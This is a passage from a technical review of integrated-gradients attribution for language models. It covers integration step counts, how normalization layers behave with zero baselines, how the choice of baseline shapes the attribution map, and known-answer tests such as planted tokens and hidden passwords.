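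More steps don't help if the arithmetic fails. Achara and colleagues found that one attribution for Llama-2-7B contained infinite or undefined values in one 16-bit number format but not in another with a wider range. They used 32-bit numbers for their most precise checks.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, extend integrated gradients to the routes that a signal can take through a network's units. They checked individual scores as well as the total. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, each route's score at 64 steps differed from its value at 512 steps by at most a hundredth of a typical score. An image transformer needed more steps. For one class of images, the gap was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. Those figures are for the class average, in which errors on different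 images can cancel.

Some recent work still uses very few steps. *GRAINS* uses 5, and *Jacobian Scopes* used 20 for the maps in which early tokens outscored "Columbia". So few steps may be enough to pick out a few useful tokens, which is what *GRAINS* needs. But a map computed this way is weak evidence that a particular function word influenced the model, or that integrated gradients itself is at fault.

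### Normalization layers and the zero baseline

Achara and colleagues found their largest gap with the zero baseline, and normalization layers are a general reason to expect trouble with that baseline. Some transformers replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by 10 or 0.1 barely changes the output of either layer. A path from a zero baseline consists of scaled-down copies of the real embeddings, so a normalization layer that receives only these copies gives nearly the same output at every point except those right next to zero.

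The vector (1, −1) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At position α the vector is (α, −α), and the first number that LayerNorm returns is

$$n(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad n'(\alpha) = \frac{\varepsilon}{(\alpha^2 + \varepsilon)^{3/2}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.00001, the output is 0 at the baseline, 0.95 at α = 0.01 and almost exactly 1 at α = 1. The exact attributions therefore add up to about 1, and 95% of that total comes from the first hundredth of the path. The slope is 316 at α = 0 but only 1.2 at α = 0.02, where a 50-step right-endpoint sum uses its first gradient.

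| Steps | Right endpoint | Midpoint | Left endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 6.35 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 3.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

At 50 steps, the right-endpoint sum misses almost the entire change, and it needs about 3,200 steps to come within 5% of the correct answer. The left-endpoint sum at 50 steps is more than six times the correct answer because it multiplies the slope of 316 by the full width of an interval.

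A left-endpoint sum is the more likely source of false credit for filler tokens, because it gives too much weight to the network's behavior on an almost empty prompt. This may have contributed to the high scores of early tokens in the "Columbia" example, where the gradients were very large at α of about 0.01. If that was one of the 20 points, the sum applied its gradients to a twentieth of the path, although they may have been that large over a much shorter stretch.

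*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves a general version of the right-endpoint result. For LayerNorm alone, with a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, the computed attributions go to zero as ε goes to zero. The proof relies on the fact that rescaling LayerNorm's input doesn't change its output when ε is negligible. Moving along the path only rescales the input, so the slope in that direction goes to zero at every point except the baseline, which the right-endpoint sum doesn't include. The exact integral stays at about 1 because the whole change in output occurs next to the baseline, over a stretch that shrinks with ε.

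The table shows that enough steps remove the instability when ε is fixed, as it is in a real model. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the instability is unavoidable with a fixed number of steps, but that is true only in the limit. The size of the embeddings matters too. If the vector is (0.1, −0.1) instead of (1, −1), the steep stretch is ten times as long, and the 50-step right-endpoint sum gives 0.68 instead of 0.03.

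Scoring tokens by the length of the attribution vector makes the problem harder to notice. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, proves that if a function's output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, halving the input doubles the gradient. In the earlier example, which is such a function, the attribution vector at (1, 1) therefore has a length of about 1.8 with 20 steps and 2.6 with 100, while the computed signed sum is 0 both times. The length keeps growing with the number of steps until the points are close enough to zero for ε to matter.

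In a complete model, other parts of the network soften the effect. A residual connection carries the token's vector past a layer and adds it to the layer's output. The output of the first attention layer reaches a substantial size very early on the path, because that layer receives normalized vectors. The next normalization layer then receives this output plus the slowly growing embedding. Suppose the two are at right angles and both have a length of 1 at the real input, with the attention output keeping that length along the path. The normalized vector's component in the direction of the embedding is

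$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1}}$$

which is 0.45 halfway along the path and 0.71 at the end. The change is now spread over the whole path, and a 50-step right-endpoint sum gives 0.70.

Position embeddings can have the same effect. BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first normalization layer. If only the token embedding starts from zero, that layer never receives a zero vector. Llama-type models instead encode position inside the attention layers, so their first normalization layer lacks this protection.

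Buehlmaier's measurements on a small transformer that applies one block repeatedly support this account, although they don't involve integrated gradients. When he shrank the block's entire input to as little as 0.3% of its normal size, the block's sensitivity to small changes rose as high as 981. When he shrank only part of the input, the sensitivity levelled off at around 4.

The softening isn't always enough. Mehri and colleagues ran integrated gradients with 50 steps and a zero baseline on seven large image transformers, all of which have residual connections. The completeness gap averaged 6.2 logits, not much better than the 8.3 for gradient times input, which has no guarantee of completeness. On CLIP-H, integrated gradients did far worse than gradient times input, with a gap of 8.2 logits against 1.3. The image transformer with gaps of 1.8% and below may have done better partly because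 its baseline was an average image instead of zeros, though the models also differ.

LibraGrad treats the divisor in each normalization layer as a constant when computing gradients. In the example with the vector (1, −1), gradient times input then gives the correct answer of 1 from a single gradient. The method makes similar changes to attention and to some activation functions. When Mehri and colleagues deleted the top-scoring parts of images, gradient times input with all these changes scored 45.1, compared with 32.1 for 50-step integrated gradients and 25.4 for a random order (higher is better). But the altered gradients differ from the original network's, so the attribution scores measure something somewhat different.

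### Placing the steps where the gradient changes

If the integrand is flat along most of the path, evenly spaced points put most of the gradient computations where few are needed. Swain and Singhi therefore choose the points that minimize their error estimate, which puts more points where the slope is steep. They measured the average slope along the path for 200 images in the Inception classifier, used it to choose the positions once, and reused those positions for about 40,000 other images. For integrated gradients, the slope was steepest near α = 0.1, where the darkened image becomes bright enough for the model to recognize.

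Better placement of the points reduced the average completeness gap from 71% to 40% of the correct total with 16 points, from 17% to 12% with 64, and from 6.6% to 6.5% with 128. It therefore helps most when there are few points, though the remaining 40% gap is still large.

Swain and Singhi choose positions for each model and use them for every input. This worked because the slopes looked similar across images, which they attribute partly to random brightness changes during training. In Makino and colleagues' experiments, the steep stretches were in different places for different texts, so one set of positions for all prompts is less likely to work for a language model.

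A standard alternative is the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces its points more closely near both ends of the path and weights them unequally. In the LayerNorm example, 50 such points give about 1.00, where 50 evenly spaced ones gave 0.03, 0.18 or 6.35. This advantage depends on the steep part being at one end. Makino and colleagues tried the same rule on BERT and RoBERTa with a nonzero baseline and found it consistently worse than an ordinary sum.

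With m points, the Gauss–Legendre rule integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute attributions from only a few gradients in networks designed for graph data, such as molecules. It replaces the usual activation functions and normalization layers with polynomial ones. A network with three such blocks needs four points. The method can't explain an existing language model because it requires a different network.

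For an existing model, a program can adapt the steps to each input. Completeness also holds for every part of the path, so the attributions between any two points must add up to the change in output between them, which two forward runs can measure. The program can compare the sum with the change in each interval and add points only where they disagree. In the LayerNorm example with 50 right-endpoint steps, the output rises by 0.99 in the first interval, but the attributions there add up to only 0.02. Splitting that interval into 50 brings the total for the whole path to 0.93 with 99 gradients, whereas 100 evenly spaced steps gave 0.11.

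This procedure still can't find errors that cancel between tokens within an interval. In the example with tokens A and B, the output is 0 along the whole path, and the false scores of +5 and −5 come from the same point. Every interval passes the check, so the program would add no points. To find these errors, it would have to compare each token's score before and after splitting an interval, which takes extra gradients even where the total is already correct.

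## How the choice of baseline changes the map

More integration steps bring the scores closer to their exact values, but those values depend on the baseline. By completeness, the scores sum to the model's output at the real input minus its output at the baseline. The map therefore explains why the model gave this output rather than its output at the baseline.

For the function F(x) = 2x, an actual input of 1 gives an output of 2. The gradient is 2 everywhere, so integrated gradients multiplies 2 by the difference between the actual input and the baseline.

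| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 |

All three attributions are correct. An input of 1 raises the output by 2 compared with an input of 0, and lowers it by 4 compared with an input of 3. Without knowing the baseline, a reader can't tell whether the input raises or lowers the output.

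### Undeserved zeros and undeserved credit

The formula multiplies the average gradient by the change from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much it matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal. The paper reports the same problem in an image classifier, where the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale when the baseline was a black image.

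Some researchers build in such a zero on purpose. *Beyond Attention* (2026) studies a model of microbial communities in which each token is the sum of a species embedding and an abundance embedding. Its baseline keeps the species embedding and replaces only the abundance embedding with the learned one for "none present". The species embedding gets a score of zero even though it affects the gradient at every point of the path. In such a map, a zero means that the researcher held something fixed, so it doesn't show whether the model used it.

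The opposite error is to credit an unimportant feature because its value is far from the baseline. Let F = 0.1x₁ + 2x₂, and suppose x₁ is always between 99 and 101 in real data, while x₂ is between 0 and 1. Across all real inputs, x₁ can change the output by at most 0.2, and x₂ by at most 2. At the input (100, 1) with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 0.1 × 100 = 10 and x₂ gets 2. With a baseline of (100, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ still gets 2. Something similar could happen in a language model if one embedding coordinate is large for every token. With a zero baseline, that coordinate could add to the score of every comma, even though it doesn't help distinguish commas from other tokens.

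### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this weakness into a test. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift, w a unit's weights and b its original bias, the unit computes the same value as before:

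$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks made the same predictions and had the same gradients, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave them different maps, because zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. When the baseline was a black image, set to the lowest pixel value in the data, the maps matched. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps for every baseline they had tried with integrated gradients.

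They concluded that attribution methods can mislead when the input changes in a way that makes no difference to the model. But the maps changed because the baseline didn't move with the input. If the baseline gets the same shift, the whole path moves too, so the gradients and scores stay the same. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) confirmed this for a uniform shift but reported that it failed for a cross-shaped one. By the algebra above, shifting the baseline should work for any fixed pattern that the biases fully cancel, so something else in that experiment probably caused the failure.

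The same test works on a language model if we add one fixed vector to every embedding in the vocabulary and have the model subtract it before the first layer. The model's behaviour on text wouldn't change, but an all-zero baseline would now represent a different input, so the map could change. Baselines made from padding tokens, mask tokens or the average embedding would shift by the same vector and give the same map as before. The input that a zero baseline represents therefore depends on where training happened to put the origin of the embedding space.

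### Blank tokens

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* describes four ways to blank out a word for a RoBERTa classifier: a zero vector, the padding token, the mask token and the average embedding.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector as the baseline, though they acknowledged that it isn't a valid input to a text network. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. This argument is weaker for Llama-type models, where a word with a small embedding can still have a large effect after RMSNorm rescales it. Zero baselines also cause numerical problems in normalization layers. Liu and colleagues blame the unfamiliar inputs near zero for the inflated scores of early tokens.

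*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes a method that blanks out some tokens while a language model continues its training. Replacing those tokens' embeddings with zero vectors often made the gradients infinite. Using the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary instead solved the problem. These gradients were for training rather than attribution, but the result suggests that language models handle an average embedding better than a zero one.

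An average embedding is still not a word, and the model never receives it in ordinary training. The usual average counts every token in the vocabulary once, so a rare fragment influences it as much as "the" does. The average may also be close to zero. If 100,000 embeddings of length 1 pointed in random directions, their average would have a length of about 0.003. Real embeddings share some directions, so their average is longer, but it's worth measuring its length before treating it as an alternative to zero.

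Padding tokens lengthen short texts so that a computer can process several texts together. The model normally ignores these tokens, so training would not teach it that padding means a missing word. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to a word with a specific meaning. Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training does change the embedding. Either would be a reason for caution in using padding as the baseline.

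Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to check that the output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores account for the whole output. Sinha Roy and Kundu ran this check on inputs made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding:

| Input | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

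A baseline of mask tokens passes the check for long texts but not for short ones. If a one-word text and a 100-word text both have an output of 2, the attribution scores add up to 0.64 for the short text and 1.93 for the long one, which makes their heatmaps hard to compare.

The check is also less useful for a language model's logits, because only differences between them matter and zero has no special meaning. Even where zero is meaningful, a near-zero output isn't enough to make a baseline suitable. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that image were the baseline, the map could contain artifacts of the altered photograph.

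One advantage of the mask token as a baseline is that BERT-type models learn to fill it in with any word. In Enguehard's tests on film reviews, which blanked out the top-scoring 20% of words, integrated gradients had a better log-odds score with the mask token than with padding in all nine combinations of model and review set. But part of that gain may come from the test itself. Gradient times input doesn't use a baseline, yet its log-odds score for BERT on IMDB reviews changed from −0.291 in the mask comparison to −0.654 in the padding comparison. The most likely explanation is that the test blanked out words with whichever token served as the baseline.

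Comprehensiveness, a second measure in the same study, seems less affected. It also removes the top 20% of words, and a higher score is better. Gradient times input on the same model and reviews scored 0.089 in one comparison and 0.087 in the other. Switching integrated gradients from padding to the mask token raised comprehensiveness in all nine combinations, for example from 0.117 to 0.302 for BERT on IMDB, so the mask token is probably the better baseline for these models. GPT-2 and many other left-to-right models have no mask token, and Enguehard suggests using padding for them.

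### A baseline chosen by the model's uncertainty

Tan distinguishes inputs that carry no information for people, for the data and for the model. A black image looks empty to a person, but it is highly informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. An average of the training data reflects the data rather than the model. Tan therefore looks for the input at which the model is least certain:

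$$x' = \arg\max_x H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)$$

Here f(x) is the list of logits, and H is the entropy, which is highest when all the classes have equal probability. On small artificial datasets where Tan knew which features mattered, the baselines with the highest entropy gave maps close to the correct ones. The correct map is unknown for handwritten digits, so Tan used a combination of several attribution methods as the reference, which makes that result harder to interpret.

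Maximum entropy can leave the choice of baseline wide open. Suppose a classifier with two classes has a logit of x₁ − x₂ in favour of the first class. Its probabilities are equal whenever x₁ = x₂, so (0, 0), (1, 1) and (5, 5) all have maximum entropy. For the real input (2, 1), these baselines give the following scores:

| Baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
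| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | −3 | 4 | 1 |

The total is the same each time, but x₁ goes from counting for the first class to counting against it. In these experiments, Tan narrowed the search by giving every feature the same baseline value, but all three baselines in the table meet that restriction. For a language model, maximum entropy would mean every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to come next. Hardly any real text would produce that, so a search would probably end at vectors unlike any words.

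### Real text as the baseline

Using a matched counterfactual sentence as the baseline avoids blank tokens. For "The capital of France is", the baseline could be "The capital of Italy is". The map then explains why the model gives "Paris" a higher score after the first prompt than after the second. The path still runs through blends of "France" and "Italy", but both ends are ordinary text.

The drawback is that "The", "capital", "of" and "is" all get zero, because they are the same in both sentences. "Capital" may be essential to the answer, but it doesn't explain the difference between France and Italy. "France" gets all the credit, and as with Sequential Integrated Gradients, two forward runs of the model would give its score without any gradients. At the token level, integrated gradients adds information only when the sentences differ in more than one place.

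A counterfactual baseline can be more useful inside the model, where a single changed word alters many activations. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes this version among the methods it compares. The path runs from a counterfactual prompt to the original one, and each internal component's score is its change in activation times the average gradient.

Matching is harder when the sentences have different lengths, because the method subtracts embeddings position by position. Achara and colleagues tried to explain how adding a test result to a medical question changed a classifier's uncertainty, measured from 0 to 1. To line up the prompt without the test result with the one that included it, they had to drop or repeat some tokens and fill gaps with padding. In one case, the test result lowered the uncertainty by 0.479 when the model read both prompts normally,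 but raised it by 0.003 when compared with the lined-up version. The scores added up to almost exactly 0.003, so the completeness gap was close to zero even though the scores explained the wrong difference. In the other three cases, lining up the prompts changed the difference by between 0.20 and 0.54.

### Averaging over many references

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a collection D of references:

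$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over randomly drawn references x′ and positions α on the path. The exact scores add up to the output at the real input minus the average output at the references. If the references are examples from the training data, the map shows how the output at the real input differs from a typical one.

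Sturmfels and colleagues present averaging attributions over several baselines as a way to avoid blindness to one colour, since a pixel is unlikely to match every baseline. This helps but doesn't remove the problem. For F(x) = 2x with an input of 1, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 2 and a baseline of 2 gives −2. These average to 0, the same attribution as a single baseline of 1 would give. In a linear model, only the average of the baselines matters, so a feature whose value equals that average gets no credit.

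To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how fast the classifier's output for the correct class fell. Random training images and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives. A blurred copy of the image did equally well as a baseline when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such tests favour baselines that represent missing pixels the same way the test does. When the researchers instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. They didn't name a best baseline, but they found that expected gradients needs more gradients than a single baseline to reach a small completeness gap.

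The number of references can be large. In their main experiments, Achara and colleagues used 256 reference questions for SmolLM3-3B and three sets of 1,024 for Llama-2-7B, after a single set of 1,024 failed their test for stable rankings. They used 128 for a closer check of one artificial prompt.

That prompt contained an eight-token test result that distinguished between two plausible diagnoses. With the 128 references as baselines, those eight tokens got 2.07% of the total size of the scores, less than an average stretch of the same length. They got 52.59% when the baseline was the lined-up version of the same question, and one of them ranked first.

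Only nine positions in the input differed from the second baseline, so every other token automatically got zero. If those nine included all eight tokens of the clue, splitting the attribution equally among them would have given the clue 89%. The result therefore doesn't show that the second baseline was better at finding the clue. Achara and colleagues also warn that the model may not rely on the clue at all, because their artificial data contained shortcuts.

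### Keeping or replacing the start marker

Many prompts contain tokens that the user didn't write, such as start markers and the chat template. Sundararajan and colleagues' baseline for their translation model keeps the start and end markers and sets all other embeddings to zero. The RoBERTa study also keeps its special tokens, so that their scores stay at zero. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, keeps the whole template and replaces only the user's text with padding and the picture with a black image.

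Suppose a model needs its start marker to work properly, so that its output is F(s, f) = s × f, where s is 1 if the marker is present and f is 1 if "France" is. Replacing both tokens in the baseline gives each a score of ½. Keeping the marker in the baseline gives "France" 1 and the marker 0. Keeping it makes sense when the goal is to find which of the user's words mattered. The marker can also dominate a heatmap because it is an attention sink, and keeping it in the baseline prevents this.

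But a map made this way isn't evidence that the marker or the template is unimportant, because a line in the template would get zero even if a refusal depended on it. Keeping the marker also doesn't prevent undue credit to the user's first word, which can attract attention of its own and still changes along the path. The automatic zero applies only to scores for the embeddings. After an attention layer, the activation of a kept token that follows the user's text contains information from that text, so it can differ between baseline and prompt and get credit.

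### A trained blank in diffusion language models

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked text, also learns to represent "no information at this position". The paper therefore uses the mask token as the baseline for its own model, Steerling-8B. Autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, have no equivalent, because their training doesn't hide parts of the prompt. According to the paper, those models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information.

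The argument is convincing as far as familiarity goes. In the standard training scheme, the share of hidden tokens is drawn evenly from 0 to 1 for each text. The chance that a given stretch of 50 tokens is completely hidden is then

$$\int_0^1 t^{50}\,dt = \frac{1}{51}$$

or about 2%, so the model meets fully masked stretches of that length regularly. BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens, so a fully masked sentence is unfamiliar to BERT even though the mask token itself isn't.

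Mask tokens can affect a model's predictions even when the model was trained on them. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave diffusion models a prompt with 50 solved examples, only 10 of them relevant, and a question with a one-token answer. They added extra mask tokens at the end and scored only the prediction at the first mask, where the answer belonged. The accuracy of LLaDA, a model trained from scratch with masks, fell steadily as they added more. With about 20 extra masks, Dream, which started from the weights of an autoregressive model, lost 6 points of accuracy in its base version and 8 in its instruction-tuned version.

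These masks came after the question, whereas an attribution baseline replaces the prompt with masks, so the experiment doesn't measure the error in a map. But it shows that a model can respond to the number of masks, and a fully masked prompt has one mask per token. Piskorz and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by training the model further to give the same prediction whatever the number of masks. A model trained this way might offer a better baseline. Fine-tuning an autoregressive model on masked prompts could give it a blank token too, though the map would then explain the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

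### Is any baseline neutral?

None of these baselines is neutral for every question. A mask token may be neutral about which word is missing, but it still carries the information that a word is there and where it is. A typical prompt from the training data is neutral only for asking how this prompt differs from typical ones. Even requiring the model's output at the baseline to be evenly split between the possible answers doesn't determine the map, because many baselines can meet that condition and each gives a different map.

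For BERT-type models and masked diffusion models, the mask token is easier to justify as a baseline than zero or padding. For an autoregressive model, a matched sentence is usually easier to justify than a blank if the question is about the words that differ between it and the input. If the question is about the whole prompt, baselines drawn from ordinary text at least start from the kind of text the model was trained on.

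The result therefore has to include the baseline. In the first example, "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" rises by 10 between an all-zero prompt and the real one, and integrated gradients assigns 4.5 of that rise to "France" and 4 to "The". The score of 4.5 for "France" is incomplete without this comparison. The comparison also makes the score for "The" look less strange, because the all-zero prompt has no words, and so no first word.

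## What tests with a known answer have found

The worked examples prove that integrated gradients can credit an irrelevant token, but they don't show how often this happens in a trained model. Counting such errors requires knowing which tokens the model uses. In a known-answer test, the experimenter arranges this in advance, for example by training the model to rely on particular words or by writing a prompt in which only one sentence contains the answer.

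### Planted words

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues altered training data so that they knew which tokens determined some of the labels. They used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. Their texts were film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments that people had marked as toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions in the copies, and labeled each copy according to those tokens alone.

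In the simplest version, a single token, #0 or #1, determines the label. In another, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a second special token is also present. In the last, both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token versions, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on that token alone.

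They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts with planted tokens, the models labeled at least 99.7% correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

An attribution method passes if it ranks the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method put in the top one or top two places, as a range over the three datasets.

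| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |

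With one planted token, each score is the share of texts in which that token ranked first. On the short sentences, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.29 for BERT, so another token ranked first in 71% of them. Guessing would do much worse, finding the right token among 20 about 5% of the time. With the mask token as the baseline, the error rate was 29% on the short sentences, 31% on the comments and 1% on the long reviews. Increasing the integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference to any of these results, so too few steps can't be the main cause of the errors.

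The best method depended on the model. Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically found only one of the two planted tokens. Gradient times input worked better for the LSTM than for BERT, at least when the rule used one token. A method that succeeded on an easy rule could still do badly on a harder one. For the LSTM on long reviews, gradient times input found the single planted token every time, but only 35% of the tokens whose effect depended on another token.

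On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same scores as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Bastings and colleagues take this to mean that extra steps from zero add nothing. BERT's first normalization layer could explain the match. If the path shrinks each token's complete input vector, including its position vector, LayerNorm undoes the shrinking. The gradients along the path then differ only in length, by the same factor for every token, so averaging them doesn't change how the tokens rank. A standard LSTM has no such layer, and the two methods' scores differ on it.

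The test establishes which tokens should rank highest, but not how much credit the others should get. A model that has learned both the planted rule and how to judge ordinary film reviews may still respond a little to "terrible". Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the planted token contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. All their figures come from one trained copy of each model.

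### A password in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, hid the answer in the prompt instead. Each prompt begins with general instructions to the model, followed by a long stretch of unrelated prose. Somewhere in that prose is a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. The researchers first checked that the model answered correctly. They then computed a score for every token as an explanation of "Yin", and measured how much of the total fell in the right places:

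$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the instructions, the secret sentence and the question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

The tests covered seven existing methods, mainly on LLaMA-2-7B. Even in the shortest prompts, every method gave more than half the credit to the unrelated prose. For the longest prompts, which had 10,000 tokens, the tests used Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best existing method misplaced about 94% of the credit on Mistral and 95% on Qwen.

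Integrated gradients was not among the seven methods tested. The paper cites Sundararajan and colleagues for gradient times input, but its appendix defines that method with a single gradient. The test also included gradient length, and both gradient methods did poorly.

Zhang and colleagues report that the misplaced credit went disproportionately to function words such as "the" and "of", and to punctuation and paragraph breaks. They illustrate this with a heatmap from AT2, a method that learns how much weight to give each attention head. This is a reason to expect similar errors from other methods, but it doesn't measure how much credit integrated gradients gives these tokens.

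One weakness of the test is that the unrelated prose may affect the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues state that it has no causal influence, but they report no ablation to confirm this. Attention weights add up to 1, so each extra token can take a little attention away from the secret sentence. Removing thousands of them might well make the model more certain of "Yin", and a method that correctly records this effect gets a lower score. Some tokens in the prose may also be attention sinks, and punctuation can carry information that the model uses.

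The hit ratio's other weakness is that it falls as the text gets longer, even if the relevant and irrelevant tokens keep the same scores. Giving every token the same score produces a hit ratio of 7.5% at 1,000 tokens and 1.9% at 4,000, so about 75 tokens count as relevant at either length. Suppose each relevant token scores 10 and each token of the unrelated prose scores 1. At 1,000 tokens, the hit ratio is 750/(750 + 925), or 45%. At 4,000 tokens, it is 750/(750 + 3,925), or 16%. A heatmap would show the relevant passages ten times as strongly as the rest in both cases.

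The reported hit ratios can be turned into a fairer comparison, the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of an unrelated one. For LLaMA-2-7B, this gives roughly:

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ unrelated, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ unrelated, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient length | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
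| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |

AT2's hit ratio fell by more than two thirds, but only because there were more unrelated tokens. Its average relevant token scored slightly higher relative to the average unrelated one at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. The two gradient methods did get worse by this measure, and at 4,000 tokens gradient times input scored the average relevant token below the average unrelated one. On Mistral-7B, however, the ratio of these two averages for gradient times input rose from 2.0 at 1,000 tokens to 2.5 at 10,000. The paper's claim that the error worsens with length is therefore true of the total but not, in general, of individual tokens.

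The gradient methods did better in a second experiment in the paper. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and checked whether the model could still answer questions about the prompts. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 79.6% of questions correctly when tokens were scored by gradient length, compared with 45.5% for the equal-scores control. With 90% removed, the figures were 41.0% and 3.6%. With 95% removed, accuracy fell to about 10% for gradient length but was still 36.2% for AT2. So the gradient scores were good enough to separate the useful half of a prompt from the rest, but poor at picking out the few tokens that mattered most.

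### Removing the top-scoring tokens

Liu and colleagues tested integrated gradients itself, on left-to-right models and ordinary text with no planted answer. They removed the tokens that a method scored highest and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. A larger fall counts in the method's favour.

The researchers used six models and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the earlier sentences. The other dataset pairs German sentences with English translations, and the model has to predict the last English word. The researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of embeddings with zeros and combined the three resulting falls into one score. Integrated gradients used 20 steps from a zero baseline.

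| Model | LAMBADA, integrated gradients | LAMBADA, gradient times input | Translation, integrated gradients | Translation, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

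Removing random tokens gave scores between 0.18 and 0.42, and integrated gradients beat the random choice in all twelve cases, so its map contains real information about these models. But it seldom did much better than gradient times input, which needs one gradient instead of 20. The two methods scored almost the same on the Qwen models, and integrated gradients scored less than half as much as gradient times input on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B. Its one clear win was on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it also beat all three of Liu and colleagues' own methods.

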